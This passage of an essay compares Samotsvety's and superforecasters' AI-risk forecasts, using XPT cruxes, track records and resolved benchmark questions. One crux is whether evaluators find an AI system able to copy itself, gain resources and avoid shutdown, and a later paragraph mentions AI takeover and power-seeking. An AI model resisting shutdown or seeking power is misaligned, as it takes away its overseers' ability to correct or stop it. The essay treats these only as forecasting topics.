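x × 1% ≤ 0.1%, which means x ≤ 10%

A consistent sceptic must therefore be at least 90% confident that their estimate will end below 1%, however good the discussion is. Such people should have predicted roughly this lack of movement. But it does show that extra hours of study don't reliably lead superforecasters to adopt Samotsvety's views.

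The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most on average. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics liked this kind of evidence because a demonstration would confirm a theory. The concerned group would become less worried if no such ability had appeared by 2030.

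*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with a different method and a small sample. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, such as AI causing large numbers of deaths. Experts also valued those questions, but put more weight on questions about whether researchers had aligned AI systems. Since all the experts were worried and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, the study couldn't separate the effect of participants' views about AI risk from that of their forecasting skill. The same problem affects any comparison between Samotsvety and superforecasters.

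Both sides in the adversarial collaboration also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a peer's change of mind would signal new evidence, though deference could play a part. Either way, a team that meets regularly can drift towards a shared view, and so can the wider community of superforecasters.

### Superforecasters on Ukraine and the Delta variant

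Lifland also argued that superforecasters had made mistakes that were obvious in advance. He gave two examples, and had stated his disagreement before the outcome both times:

- Superforecasters put the chance that Russia would not invade Ukraine at 84%, while Lifland gave 55%. Russia invaded a few weeks later.
- During the Delta wave of Covid, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that a seven-day measure of new cases would rise above 140,000, and a 2% chance that it would rise above 210,000. It peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called this weak evidence, but still thought 2% had been far too low.

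In the Ukraine case, Lifland had given the actual outcome a 45% probability, while the superforecasters had given it 16%. This favours him by a factor of 2.8, which is modest evidence from a single event. He acknowledged that Metaculus had been close to his figure.

A commenter objected that anyone who looks for obvious errors will find some even in an excellent group's forecasts. A perfectly calibrated team that gives 85% to each of 50 separate outcomes will be wrong about seven or eight times. A fair test would choose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Lifland agreed, but said this was difficult because most superforecaster predictions are private. He had looked at the superforecasters' public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days, and it showed only about five forecasts at a time, so he had not searched through thousands of cases. He said he would welcome a tournament between Samotsvety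 and superforecasters.

The commenter who raised the objection had predicted more than 100,000 Covid cases with 98% confidence around that time, and later conceded that this supported Lifland's claim that the superforecasters had made an avoidable mistake. Still, two examples can't establish how the groups compare overall, and neither involves AI.

### Samotsvety's track record

Lifland considered the results on INFER stronger evidence than either example. INFER uses the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes. A relative score compares a forecaster's errors with other people's, and a negative one means smaller errors. Samotsvety reports these results:

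| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | Not given |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

Individual members finished first, second, fourth and fifth in 2021. When Lifland wrote up the 2022 forecasts, he said that he, Yagudin and Sempere held three of the top four places on INFER's leaderboard, and that no superforecaster had done better. The team scores are probably totals over many questions, since a single Brier score on such platforms can't exceed 2. If so, a team could improve its score by answering more questions as well as by answering them accurately.

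Scores from Good Judgment Open are easier to interpret. The team's page lists them for eight of the eleven people who answered the 2022 survey, alongside the median score. Their Brier scores range from 63% to 79% of the median and average 71%, so their errors were clearly smaller than typical users' errors. But Samotsvety invited many members because of records like these, and some of those records will have included good luck, which is less likely to continue after a person joins.

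Samotsvety's more recent results also look good. A commenter on the XPT announcement said that the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford for strong performance in two consecutive years of his forecasting contest. The commenter said all three gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster, but warned that the sample was tiny and that social ties might explain the pattern.

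Alexander had earlier gone further, writing in a passage that Samotsvety quotes on its home page that if forecasting tournaments exist to show whom to trust, they had picked out this team. This conclusion is reasonable for tournament questions, which are mostly about politics and technology and usually resolve within a year. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions over periods of up to two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The period from September 2022 to 2100 is more than 130 times as long.

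There is a little evidence about longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts forecast some slow-moving political trends over 25 years. The experts were more accurate than simple extrapolation from base rates, but much less accurate than they were over periods of two years or less. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts to 2100, or for events with no precedent.

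### How the XPT's first questions turned out

Some of the XPT's short-range questions now have answers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, including several on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

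| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

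Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters had expected an AI to first win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. On average, the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. General improvements in language models affected all four results, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

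The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters performed about equally well across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse on those questions. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting faster technological change made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

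The AI results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' 2022 dates for AGI. People who thought these achievements were years away probably also put the later stages too far in the future, and superforecasters have since moved their AGI dates much earlier. Samotsvety's shorter timelines look better by comparison, although the tournament did not score the team separately.

Even the evidence on dates is limited. A system can win a mathematics medal and still be unable to do most jobs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later, though the second group did very slightly better. The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by 2030 will be a more direct test.

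The results can't show whether Samotsvety was right about takeover. A benchmark score measures how well a system performs a task, not whether the system would seek power, whether a company would release it anyway, or whether people could stop it. A forecaster who badly underestimated the Olympiad result could still be right that AGI will be fairly safe.

The institute also checked whether participants with better short-range forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting Samotsvety's estimates because of its track record, and also the opposite case for trusting the superforecasters' estimates because of theirs. So far, accuracy on questions that resolve within three years is little help in judging whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

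### Predicting other participants' forecasts

One XPT result favours the lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range judgment, because someone who can predict what a wide range of informed people think may also weigh evidence well.

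But the skill may partly reflect having typical views. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a participant whose own estimates were near the middle of the group would predict the group more easily. If most participants gave low estimates, the best predictors would tend to give low ones too, whether or not these were correct. However, participants also had to predict the experts' forecasts, which were considerably higher, and someone who assumed that everybody shared a very low estimate would have done badly on that part.

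This finding is weak evidence against Samotsvety's 25%. Predicting other people's opinions tests accuracy less directly than predicting events does, and on events whose outcomes are known, the participants with lower risk estimates were no more accurate than the rest.
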